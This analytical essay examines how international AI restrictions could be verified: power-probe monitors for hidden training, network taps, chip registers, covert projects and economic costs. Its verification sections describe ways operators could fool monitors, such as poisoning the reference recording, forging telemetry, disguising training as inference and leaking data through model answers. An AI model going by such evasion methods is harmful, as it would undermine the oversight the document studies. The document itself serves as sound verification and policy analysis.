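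Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different method on the same type of chip. A monitor learned the electrical pattern of the operator's declared work and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

This method depends on a clean reference recording. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor will usually raise constant false alarms, which the inspectors would notice. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to classify training as permitted and raise no alarm. Inspectors could check the monitor by running some training themselves, though Kimpson found that this does not expose every such failure.

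Both experiments used a single chip, and it is unclear how well the results would apply to a large data centre. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could instead put probes on 100 chips chosen at random, which would produce about 11 an hour. If a hidden training run used 5,000 of the 100,000 chips, about five of the monitored chips would be part of it, and five alarms at once would stand out. This works only if the operator cannot steer the run away from the monitored chips. Even then, small experiments could escape notice.

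Two simpler methods look less reliable. One is to measure a data centre's power use from outside. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five non-training loads that drew power in a similar rhythm to training, and all five scored as training. The other is to use the power, temperature and activity readings that chips already report. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used such readings from 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, and reached about 98% accuracy. But the operator's own software collects these readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that it could forge them or replay old ones. The readings might be enough for routine reporting within one country, but a rival government would have little reason to trust them.

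### Modified networks and chips

Inspectors could also limit what the hardware can do. With 2025 methods, chips exchange much more data during training than during inference. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest connecting the chips with low-bandwidth cables, which would allow inference but not large-scale training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The AI Futures Project thinks preparing such "inference-only" modifications in advance could make an international agreement much cheaper and faster to set up.

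Barnett and colleagues gave inference-only hardware a medium grade, meaning it still needs significant work. Plan A allows one or two years to prepare monitoring for its data centres. Inference-only hardware would also offer less protection if developers found ways to train with less communication between chips, which is one reason MIRI would ban research on training across scattered sites.

Network taps would monitor the data that enters and leaves a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device on the outside connection that calculates a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal it. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure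 facility, which reruns the computation to check that the operator described it correctly.

Random checks can be efficient. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, the chance that 3,200 checks find at least one of them is

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would need guards or other physical monitoring to ensure that the site has no hidden connections. It would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the site, but would not detect the work itself. Some information could still leave inside the AI's ordinary answers. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage.

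Mechanisms built into the chips could eventually report or limit their use without inspectors on site. They are the least mature option, and Barnett and colleagues gave them the lowest grade, reserved for methods without a working prototype. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a government trying to cheat in secret, although weaker versions might take months. Producing new chips with these mechanisms could take another four years. Scher and colleagues hope that adding them to existing chips would take one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

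### Why zero is easier to check than 5%

A ban on all training gives inspectors a clear test, because any confirmed parameter update at a declared site is a violation. Under the AI Futures Project's 70/25/5 split, some training is legal, so detecting it would not by itself show a violation. Inspectors would have to add up a company's compute across all its sites and rented chips, then determine how much went to customers, published safety research and capabilities.

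Sampling error would be a fairly small problem. If inspectors could classify every record correctly, 3,200 random records would let them estimate a 5% share to within about 0.8 percentage points. Classification errors could matter much more. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and is allowed to use 5,000 of them for capabilities research. If 3% of the other 95,000 secretly do the same work and inspectors misclassify it, the company is using 7,850 chips for capabilities research, 57% more than the rule allows.

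A cap on FLOP per run is easier to check than a percentage split, but harder to check than a ban. Inspectors would not need to judge the purpose of each run, but they would have to link chips to runs and check that nobody continued a finished run under another name. They could rerun parts of a declared run to test whether the company had reported its code, data and compute correctly.

Reinforcement learning makes all of these checks harder, because much of it is inference. The model can attempt tasks on different chips from the ones that compute the updates, so an inspector looking only for updates would mistake much of the work for serving customers. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson tested power probes on fine-tuning, so their results do not show how well the probes would work on reinforcement learning.

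This problem is smaller under a complete ban on training. The attempts improve the model only when somebody uses them in an update, and inspectors could look for updates, although a company could save the attempts until the ban ended. Under a percentage split, the attempts themselves count as research, so inspectors would have to find out who requested them and where the results went. That requires customer records and auditors inside the company as well as sensors.

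### Checking a research ban

Inspectors can't verify a ban on research by counting equipment, so under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked in neighbouring fields. They could track where these people worked and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research. Whistleblowers could report violations confidentially, even if they had signed non-disclosure agreements, and other countries would offer them and their families asylum.

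Inspectors could also check permitted training runs for methods that aren't on MIRI's whitelist, but they would find a new method only once somebody used it in a run large enough to need approval.

After a credible tip, the coalition could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But its Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and the first members would be the United States and China. The draft as written would apparently let either country block an inspection of its own sites. Each government would therefore depend heavily on its own intelligence services, which the draft allows it to use.

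Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to tracking key researchers, but think monitoring their work would still take significant effort. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only two, both from MIRI, include monitoring researchers' employment.

MIRI's researchers think monitoring AI researchers is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. They counted 2,708 contributors named in publications on six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Because some companies publish no such lists, they estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential. Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would take about 20 interviews per working day. Interviewing all of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI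 conferences would take about 280.

The estimate seems reasonable as a count of people who have helped build a frontier model, but less convincing as a count of people who could make an important discovery. MIRI itself estimates that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun invented a training method that is now widely used. A register of researchers would also not cover AI systems that do research. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence services to notice large secret projects, but admit that a few researchers working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be harder to find.

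Past agreements provide better evidence for inspecting sites than for monitoring research. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. Inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years of the START I nuclear weapons treaty. The research precedents include the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Incentives and professional norms may have helped in both cases, but neither arrangement required proof that nobody was working in secret.

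The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons but had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after ratifying it. A broad ban on AI research with weak verification could fail in the same way.

### Access to models and trust in assessors

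To enforce a capability ceiling, inspectors would have to test every model that might exceed it, including those a company uses only internally. Compute records would help them find these models. If the records showed a large training run but the company declared no model from it, inspectors would know to ask what the run had produced.

The AI Futures Project describes several levels of access for auditors. A company could answer a fixed set of questions or let auditors run tests, as companies did for METR's risk report. It could also give auditors the same access to its systems that employees have, as Anthropic has done for METR, or let them work inside the company. Test access might be enough to verify a capability ceiling if the list of models was complete. Verifying a limit on risk requires much more, because auditors must also judge whether the company would respond properly to signs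 of danger.

Even with full access, two honest assessors could disagree. Suppose the limit on a company's monthly risk of causing an AI takeover is 1%, and an American assessor estimates the risk at 0.5% while a Chinese assessor estimates it at 2%. If the two estimates count equally, the average is 1.25%, and the company has to reduce its risk. If the American estimate counts for three quarters, the average is 0.875%, and the company may continue. The choice of weights could decide the outcome, and inspecting the company further would not show which weights were right.

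To enforce a rule that lets developers use only older models for research, auditors would need records of how a company's staff used newer ones. They would need the least access to enforce limits on public release, since outsiders can see which products a company sells.

### Protecting secrets during inspection

Inspectors who see enough to enforce an agreement might also see customers' data, model weights, valuable algorithms or military work. Power probes reveal less than access to the software, but Gargiulo and Kulp report that researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models. Recording less detail might reduce this danger, and their classifier performed almost as well when they kept only one measurement in 256.

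Cankaya and colleagues' hashes would keep most data from inspectors, but only if both governments trusted the equipment. Their design includes passive optical splitters, which let each side observe what the other receives, so neither has to trust a chip made by its rival.

The AI Futures Project also suggests using AI auditors to read confidential records, because a company could shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards. Both sides would first have to trust the AI, and Barnett and colleagues gave automated auditing their lowest grade for readiness. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement mathematically without revealing the data behind it. The AI Futures Project thinks such software methods could work well against companies, but that an agreement between governments would also need more secure hardware, such as network taps.

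Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest case. MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at these sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might consider this unfair. This arrangement would also weaken inspections at some of the places where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

### Comparing the restrictions

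Barnett and colleagues graded individual measures in 2025, not whole agreements. The readiness ratings below combine those grades with experiments and designs from 2026, so they are rough. The ratings all apply to declared sites and known developers. Undeclared chips could undermine any of the limits on training or research.

| Restriction | What inspectors would observe | Readiness | Main way to be wrong |
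|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to AI chip production | Factories and their equipment | High for a complete shutdown | A factory still making other chips also makes AI chips |
| All AI chips switched off | Power supply, seals and chip counts | High | The register is incomplete |
| No training, but inference allowed | Parameter updates and connections between chips | Medium; power probes tested on single chips | Training passes as inference |
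| Cap on FLOP per run | Compute, code and data for each run | Medium | A company reports one run as several |
| R&D cap or inference floor | Purpose of all compute and identity of customers | Medium at best | Research passes as customer service |
| Only older models for research | Training dates and records of internal use | Medium at best | Auditors misjudge what counts as research |
| Research ban | Researchers, their work and methods in permitted runs | High for tracking people, medium for monitoring work | A small group or an AI system works unnoticed |
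| Capability ceiling | Test results for every internal model | Medium | Tests miss an ability or a model |
| Limit on risk | Safety cases, internal records and company practices | Low for reliable numerical estimates | Assessors are biased or share a mistake |
| Limit on public release | Products and published weights | High | A company gives selected customers private access |

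## What would escape the restrictions

Even perfect inspections at declared sites would leave four gaps. Some countries might not join the agreement, some chips would be missing from the register, people could keep using models they had already downloaded, and research ideas would continue to spread. The gaps would also make each other worse, because a covert project could run a downloaded model on hidden chips and improve it with published methods.

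### Countries outside the agreement

Estimates of how long the United States could halt alone before China caught up give some idea of how much outsiders matter. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project estimated about a year in August 2026, although it puts the current American lead at only four to eight months. It expects China to slow once the United States stops, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using methods that American researchers discovered. If China took 12 months to close a gap of four to eight months, it would be advancing at between a third and two thirds of its present pace. The six-month estimate is roughly what one would expect if China's pace did not change.

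To distil a model, a developer asks it a large number of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. This requires only ordinary customer access, not the weights, so if American companies stopped training but kept selling their best models, Chinese developers could still distil those. Distillation is much more useful for catching up than for getting ahead, so the halt in American progress would slow Chinese developers only when they approached the same level and had to find the next improvements themselves. The one-year estimate therefore looks a little optimistic. A year seems a better estimate of when China would move clearly ahead than of when it would draw level, unless the American companies also restricted access or had much better models that they had never released.

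There is some evidence of this dependence. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents from the past three years and reports that the military buys models trained on American compute or distilled from American models. This confirms the practice but does not show how much slower Chinese progress would be without it. The Institute for Progress wants several American agencies to help companies prevent hostile distillation. If that worked, an American halt could last longer.

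Theft could shorten the American lead over China. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign government's hackers, so China might obtain a powerful new model soon after an American company trained it. In that case, slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of AI capability than racing would.

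An agreement that included China would still leave out everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years, but say it is unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American security think tank CNAS, puts 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI in the United States and China. The other 10% is at least as large as China's own share. Forethought gives the split before Plan A as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for the rest of the world. Many countries share that 12%, and none of them has China's record of building competitive models, but governments around the world are now funding their own AI projects.

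The two powers would have considerable influence over these countries. Astral Codex Ten argues that every company that can design or make advanced AI chips is in the United States, China or a state that depends closely on one of them. MIRI's proposal would offer new members security and access to AI infrastructure, and would impose sanctions on countries that refused to join. The couple of years is probably best understood as the time available to bring other countries in. Bringing them in would become more important under Plan A, because the rest of the world's share of compute would rise to 45% by 2040, more than either power would have.

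### Undeclared chips

Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most of these chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are the size of small cities and use entire power plants' worth of electricity. Investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Some of this work doesn't require official powers. Epoch AI maps American sites from satellite images, building permits and other local documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

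The missing 1.5% is close to a pessimistic case. The plan's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China's diversion and the United States' side of the plan are carried out competently. It estimates that China could then hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029 in the scenario. The branch of the scenario in which China cheats uses a figure of 500,000.

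Smuggling offers a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. It is also 3.3% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide, more than twice the share that Plan A estimates a determined government would hide.

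Smugglers hid these chips from American officials, but many may now be in ordinary data centres that China would declare. The smuggled share shrinks as the world's stock grows. If smuggling had stopped in 2025, those 660,000 chips would be only 0.33% of the scenario's 200 million in 2029. An agreement signed sooner would begin with fewer chips to find, but a larger proportion of them might already be missing from the records.

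### How far a covert project would get

The authors claim that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why this would take over ten years when the leading company had been about to do it in one, the reply was that compute is a key driver of progress and a covert project would have very little.

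The formula for a cut in research compute, discussed earlier, allows a check. It makes progress about six times slower after a tenfold cut. Extended to a thirtyfold cut, it gives

30^0.78 ≈ 14,

or between 6 and 22 using the ends of the 80% interval. One year's work would then take about 14 years, which fits the authors' claim, although the formula comes from a version of their own forecasting model. The result depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. If a leading laboratory had 15 million H100-equivalents for research, a project with 500,000 would have a thirtieth as many. A project with the supplement's median of 1.5 million would have a tenth, and could do the same work in about six years.

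Another critic in the same discussion believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a 14-year covert project would need to replace all its chips at least twice while inspectors were tracking new production, which would support the authors' case. The authors estimate a roughly 10% chance that a covert project would outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2040 without being detected. They think it much more likely, at about 50%, that the agreement will have dissolved or badly degraded by then.

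These estimates are for Plan A, where legal AI keeps improving. Under a long halt, a slow covert project could eventually overtake everyone. One author imagines a covert project with 100,000 chips. It would gain little advantage under Plan A, but if other countries had dismantled their chip industries, it might be only a few years from automating AI research by 2040. The critic who had proposed dismantling those industries was less worried, because a hidden AI in a world with few chips and robots would have to build its own, and other countries would probably notice. Under Plan A, it might instead seize part of an enormous legal stock. The critic also thinks spies would be more than 70% likely to discover the project.

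Both arguments are plausible, and they concern different dangers. A halt makes it easier for a covert project to become the world's most advanced, while Plan A gives such a project more to take over if it succeeds.

### Models already released

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If an agreement banned new releases from the day of signing, people could keep models about as capable as the best closed models were four months before.

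The longer governments wait, the more capable these models will be. If open-weight models keep pace with the frontier trend that Ho and colleagues measured, the best model anyone can download will improve with each year of delay by about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A later agreement could restrict future models just as strictly and still leave much more dangerous ones in circulation.

People disagree about how dangerous existing models would be. One critic of Plan A, who wants a blanket ban on new models, would allow existing ones to stay in use because those already widely deployed probably won't cause a loss of control. Another reader worries that newly published techniques could raise existing open-weight models to dangerous levels. The first view seems reasonable for models that are poor at research, but it becomes harder to defend once a downloaded model can do a researcher's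 job.

At that point, released models would also solve the covert project's staffing problem. Suppose the project ran an open-weight model on a tenth of its 500,000 chips, at 30% of the chips' peak speed. If each token took 10¹² FLOP, it could run about 150,000 copies, each writing 100 tokens per second. Nobody outside the project would see what the copies were working on, whereas a company selling access to a closed model can monitor its customers.

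### Ideas that spread

Governments could try to keep new methods secret. A critic in the discussion of Plan A points to American restrictions on military radar and nuclear weapons, which have for decades limited what experts may publish or teach. The critic also argues that AI has advanced largely because researchers gave their discoveries away, as Google did when it published the transformer. Restricting publication would therefore slow research as well as keep its results from spreading.

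One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. Another reply raises a problem that may be more serious. If Chinese and American officials worked inside each other's laboratories, as the critic suggested, both governments would learn about any extremely efficient algorithm. This secrecy would keep the algorithm from small groups and other countries, but not from the two governments best placed to run a covert project.

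Publication, which Plan A prefers, keeps ideas from nobody and relies on there being fewer of them. The AI Futures Project's rough estimates of leakage make it possible to compare the two approaches. If legal methods become g times as efficient each year and a share s of the gain leaks, measured in orders of magnitude, leaks alone would make up for a thirtyfold shortage of chips after

ln 30 / (s × ln g) years.

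The covert project could then train as effectively as a leading laboratory could when the deal began.

| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Legal methods improve 3-fold per year | Legal methods improve 1.5-fold per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.6 years | 13 years |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 6.6 years | 18 years |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 22 years | 60 years |

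The calculation leaves out the project's own discoveries, so the real times could be shorter. One comparison supports the paper's claim that slowing research can matter more than hiding it. Full publication with slow progress gives 13 years, about twice as long as filtered transparency with fast progress. But strict secrecy gives more time than either, even if legal research continues at full speed.

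Forethought suggests a third approach, in which legal developers strongly favour methods that work only with large amounts of compute. They could then publish these methods without helping small groups much. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of the most important methods are already like this.

This would offer less protection against a government. A covert project with 500,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed could complete a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than 60 times the estimate for GPT-4, so it could use most methods that depend on scale. The approach also fits poorly with a low compute cap. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, legal developers could not use methods that needed larger runs, and only the covert project could exploit them.

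### The main leak in each restriction

More efficient methods would be the main way around a compute cap. Hidden chips are also dangerous, but only a government or a very large organisation could assemble hundreds of thousands of them. Better methods make every existing chip more useful, including chips in clusters too small to monitor, so more and more groups could exceed the intended level of capability as methods improve.

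Research would escape a ban mainly through people, who keep what they know when a laboratory closes and can move to another country much more easily than a data centre can. A ban that covered only the United States and China might therefore shorten the couple of years it would otherwise take the next country to catch up. The critic who favours secrecy concedes that other governments may invest more in AI research if Washington withholds its results from them.

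A government can stop a company from selling a model, but this does little to limit the model's use once somebody has published or stolen the weights, because others can then run copies. Keeping unreleased models secure therefore matters more for limits on deployment than closely supervising sales.

### Evidence that would narrow the estimates

Governments could test the 98.5% figure before negotiating. Investigators could try to find every large AI cluster in a friendly country using shipment records, satellite images and electricity data, then compare their list to a full inventory supplied by that country. The Institute for Progress recommends that American officials track sales of American chips, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation. Data on how quickly chips fail would help governments estimate how long a hidden stock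 could last.

To learn how well published methods work for developers with less compute, a company could give a separate team its latest methods and a thirtieth of its compute, then measure how much of the improvement the team could reproduce.

The best way to improve estimates of China's catch-up time would be to compare how quickly Chinese developers match American models they can query and models they cannot. If they match both equally quickly, distillation matters less than the AI Futures Project believes, and the six-month estimate is probably closer. If they take much longer to match the restricted models, an American halt could last a year or more before China caught up. Researchers could begin with the cybersecurity abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI already withhold from ordinary customers.

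## What each restriction would cost

A restriction can work well and still cost more than governments are willing to pay. Companies would lose some revenue immediately. Some investments, such as half-built data centres, would lose their purpose. People would get the benefits of better models later, or not at all. Share prices already reflect the revenue investors expect, so adding a fall in share prices to the lost revenue would count the same loss twice.

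### What each restriction touches

After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Amazon later raised its plan to $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, July 2026), and Google's parent company raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, July 2026).

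AI developers earn much less than this. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). OpenAI's was nearly $70 billion a year, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Neither figure is audited, and both scale up recent sales to a full year. The OpenAI figure is especially uncertain because The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion in August.

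The planned spending is more than five times the two developers' combined rate of about $135 billion. The comparison is loose because the four companies also build data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers. But they are clearly building for much more AI revenue than exists today. A restriction that prevented growth could therefore do great financial damage even if it preserved current sales.

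| Restriction | Revenue now | Investment at risk | Benefits delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Little direct loss | Chips and data centres planned for training | Uses that need a larger model |
| R&D cap or inference floor | May rise if customers want the freed compute | Research clusters that cannot serve customers | Better models of every kind |
| Deployment limit or tax | Direct loss | Data centres built to serve customers | Uses of models that already exist |
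| Halt to chip and data-centre construction | Suppliers lose orders; owners of existing chips may gain | Factories, building sites and power plants | Cheaper and wider use of AI |
| Research ban | Little direct loss | Researchers' skills and university laboratories | Better methods, including for science and medicine |

Stopping all training and experiments at the five best-resourced AI developers would free at most about 30% of the world's AI chips, if about 60% of their compute goes to R&D, as at Anthropic in 2025. Together, the five use less than half of the world's AI compute. Many of the freed chips could run models for customers instead, probably at lower prices. The larger loss would come from chips and buildings that companies had ordered for future training.

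A halt to construction, such as the hardware freeze that Forethought favours, would hurt suppliers most. Nvidia earned $89 billion from data centres in the quarter to 26 July, Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). At that rate, a year without new AI data centres would put about $356 billion of sales at risk for Nvidia alone. Power companies that had built plants for the new sites would need other customers. Existing chips would become scarcer, so their owners could charge more for them, and AI users would pay part of the increase.

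A deployment limit that reduced OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales by a fifth would cost them about $27 billion a year. Their customers would also lose whatever the service was worth to them beyond its price, which company accounts do not record.

By comparison, the direct cost of a research ban looks small. Roughly 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Paying each of them an assumed $300,000 a year to work on something else would cost $21 billion a year, about 3% of the four companies' planned spending. The discoveries they would have made could be worth far more, and some of the researchers would lose skills that take years to rebuild.

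### A developer that keeps selling

The effect on a single company depends on its contracts. A hypothetical developer with $60 billion in yearly revenue might spend $20 billion on inference compute, $30 billion on R&D compute and $15 billion on staff and everything else, losing $5 billion a year. If it stopped only its final training runs, and they made up a tenth of R&D compute, it would save $3 billion and still lose $2 billion.

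Now suppose the company also stops experiments but keeps selling its existing models. The table shows its yearly profit or loss in billions of dollars. In the last column, the company has to honour its compute contracts but recovers half of their cost by renting the chips to others.

| | Before the halt | Can cancel R&D compute | Must pay, but recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales stay at $60 billion | −5 | +25 | +10 |
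| Prices fall 30%, with no extra sales | −23 | +7 | −8 |

In the short run, the company could become very profitable. An international halt would help because rivals could not release better models either. But the freed compute and open-weight models could push prices down. If the company cancelled its contracts, the cloud company that had built the data centres would bear the loss.

The company's shareholders could lose heavily even in the best case. A constant profit of $25 billion a year is worth $250 billion to an investor who wants a 10% return. If investors had valued the company at $1 trillion because they expected rapid growth, it would lose three quarters of that value even though it had started making money.

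### Published estimates

There appears to be no rigorous published estimate of the cost of a pause or compute cap. The most direct attempt is *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a model by an investor who blogs. It assumes that an international agency slows AI progress fivefold for two years from the start of 2028. In this scenario, spending on training falls by 90%, and afterwards AI improves at half the rate it would have without regulation.

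In the model, a pause makes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fall 27.8% immediately, and the index is still down 17.6% after a year. AI laboratories lose 69% of their value and chip companies lose 56%. Companies outside AI lose 12%, but recover almost completely within a year. AI companies also borrow less, so interest rates in 2029 are about 7%, compared with 11% without a pause, which would make investment cheaper for everyone else.

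In the model, a one-year pause causes a 27.5% fall and a four-year pause a 29.6% fall. The length of the pause hardly matters because investors in the model care mainly about the distant future. With a two-year pause, less than 1% of the AI revenue lost up to 2040 would be lost during the pause itself. The model has AI revenue reaching $200 trillion in 2040 without a pause, which is more than the world's annual output today. If expected growth were much lower, the crash would be much smaller.

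The investor calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary". The results also list the AI sector's loss as $839.51 trillion in one line, though they value the entire market at $72 trillion before the pause. The estimate is useful for comparing assumptions, but the headline percentage deserves little weight. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* commented that money leaving AI would move to its next-best use. If so, the lasting loss would come mostly from lower productivity, not from the crash.

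*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, estimates that productivity loss by comparing an economy that limits AI to assisting people with one that also uses autonomous AI workers. Across 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, the second economy grew 3.8 percentage points faster per year on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points. If AI workers became able to copy themselves one year earlier, the median gain was worth 60% of a year's GDP at a discount rate of 8%, with a range of 20% to 380% from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

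These figures are closer to an upper bound on the cost of delay than to a best estimate, because Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment and leaves out catastrophes, unemployment and adjustment costs. His model also suggests that a partial restriction could eliminate most of the gains. Growth rose only slightly when AI made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, and the largest gains came when AI did at least 90% of research. But the model covers research in every field, and a limit only on using AI for AI research would leave other fields free to use it.

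A good estimate would start from a specific restriction, because a training cap and a construction halt affect different companies. It would have to model how quickly chips, workers and money could move to other uses, and when investors expected the slowdown to end. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model, has several of the necessary parts. It links investment in compute to AI capabilities, automation and economic growth, and includes the cost of adjusting investment quickly. Researchers could add a compute cap to such a model and run it with several rates of growth. They would then need to subtract the harm the restriction prevented, including from job losses.

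Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would cause losses to industry, financial markets and future users, but they argue that it would help prevent mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability. Continued access to existing models would preserve some of AI's benefits. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if AI progress stopped today, businesses would spend the next 20 years finding uses for current models, with effects comparable to the internet's.

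### Doubling the economy during a slowdown

Plan A depicts a slowdown with the fastest economic growth in history. Kokotajlo argues that AI systems as good as top experts would act like extra workers. Their number could double once or twice a year, as fast as factories could produce chips and robots. Once they outnumbered human workers, the whole economy would grow at about the same rate. In the scenario, governments find this too disruptive and hold growth to roughly one doubling a year by capping compute and robots with permits that companies can trade.

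*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review by the investor who modelled the pause, puts the scenario's growth rate at a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. At 80%, output doubles about every 14 months and rises 61-fold in seven years. The reviewer expects growth of 30% to 60% a year, which would still multiply output by 6 to 27 over the same period.

The gains from growth would still need to be shared. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and most people depend on a dividend that governments fund partly by selling the permits. The reviewer reports a payment of $45,000 in 2032 and thinks a near-total pause would be less politically stable because it could not offer as much.

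Plan A assumes its growth rate, so the rate is not evidence that slowing AI would be cheap. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) offers some independent support for the rate, arguing from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

The word "fully" matters because the tasks left to people can limit the gains from automation. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* accepts that AI might accelerate growth, but expects these "weak links" to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to do the tasks computers cannot. American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years despite many major inventions.

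Weak links could easily prevent the growth in Plan A. If the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and people still have to do 5% of them at today's speed, output can rise at most 20-fold. For output to rise 61-fold, that share would have to fall below 1.6%. Permits, land, energy or slow experiments could limit growth in the same way. The economy can avoid some of these limits by replacing one kind of work with another, but it would have to do so almost everywhere within a few years.

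Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years, with others who think growth above 30% a year is plausible. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists forecasts of 1.5 and 2.8 extra percentage points of growth a year. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. GATE's default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which astonished the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

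The output lost to delay varies just as much. If AI adds 1.5 points to yearly growth, postponing that gain by five years leaves output about 7% lower than it would have been. If AI adds 2.8 points, the shortfall is 13%. If delay means growing 2% a year instead of 80%, the shortfall is 94%. Plan A avoids most of this loss only if growth continues under its restrictions. A complete halt that also prevented the automation Plan A allows would forgo nearly all of that growth.

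### Whether delay costs lives

In a 2026 paper that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case against a long slowdown. If safe superintelligence could cure most diseases and greatly extend life, the people who die during a delay, about 60 million each year, would lose that chance. Considering only people alive today, Bostrom concludes that a delay is usually worthwhile only if it lasts a few years at most. This can hold even if the initial risk from superintelligence is as high as 99%, because the length of a worthwhile delay depends on how fast further work reduces the risk.

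Carlsmith replies that future generations matter too, and that the yearly chance of dying from other causes is fairly low. A short calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Let P be the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers built it now, and d the amount by which another year of safety work would reduce that chance. Let m be the yearly risk of death that safe superintelligence would remove. Someone's chance of surviving is 1 − P without the delay and (1 − m)(1 − P + d) with it. Waiting is better if

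d > m × (1 − P) / (1 − m).

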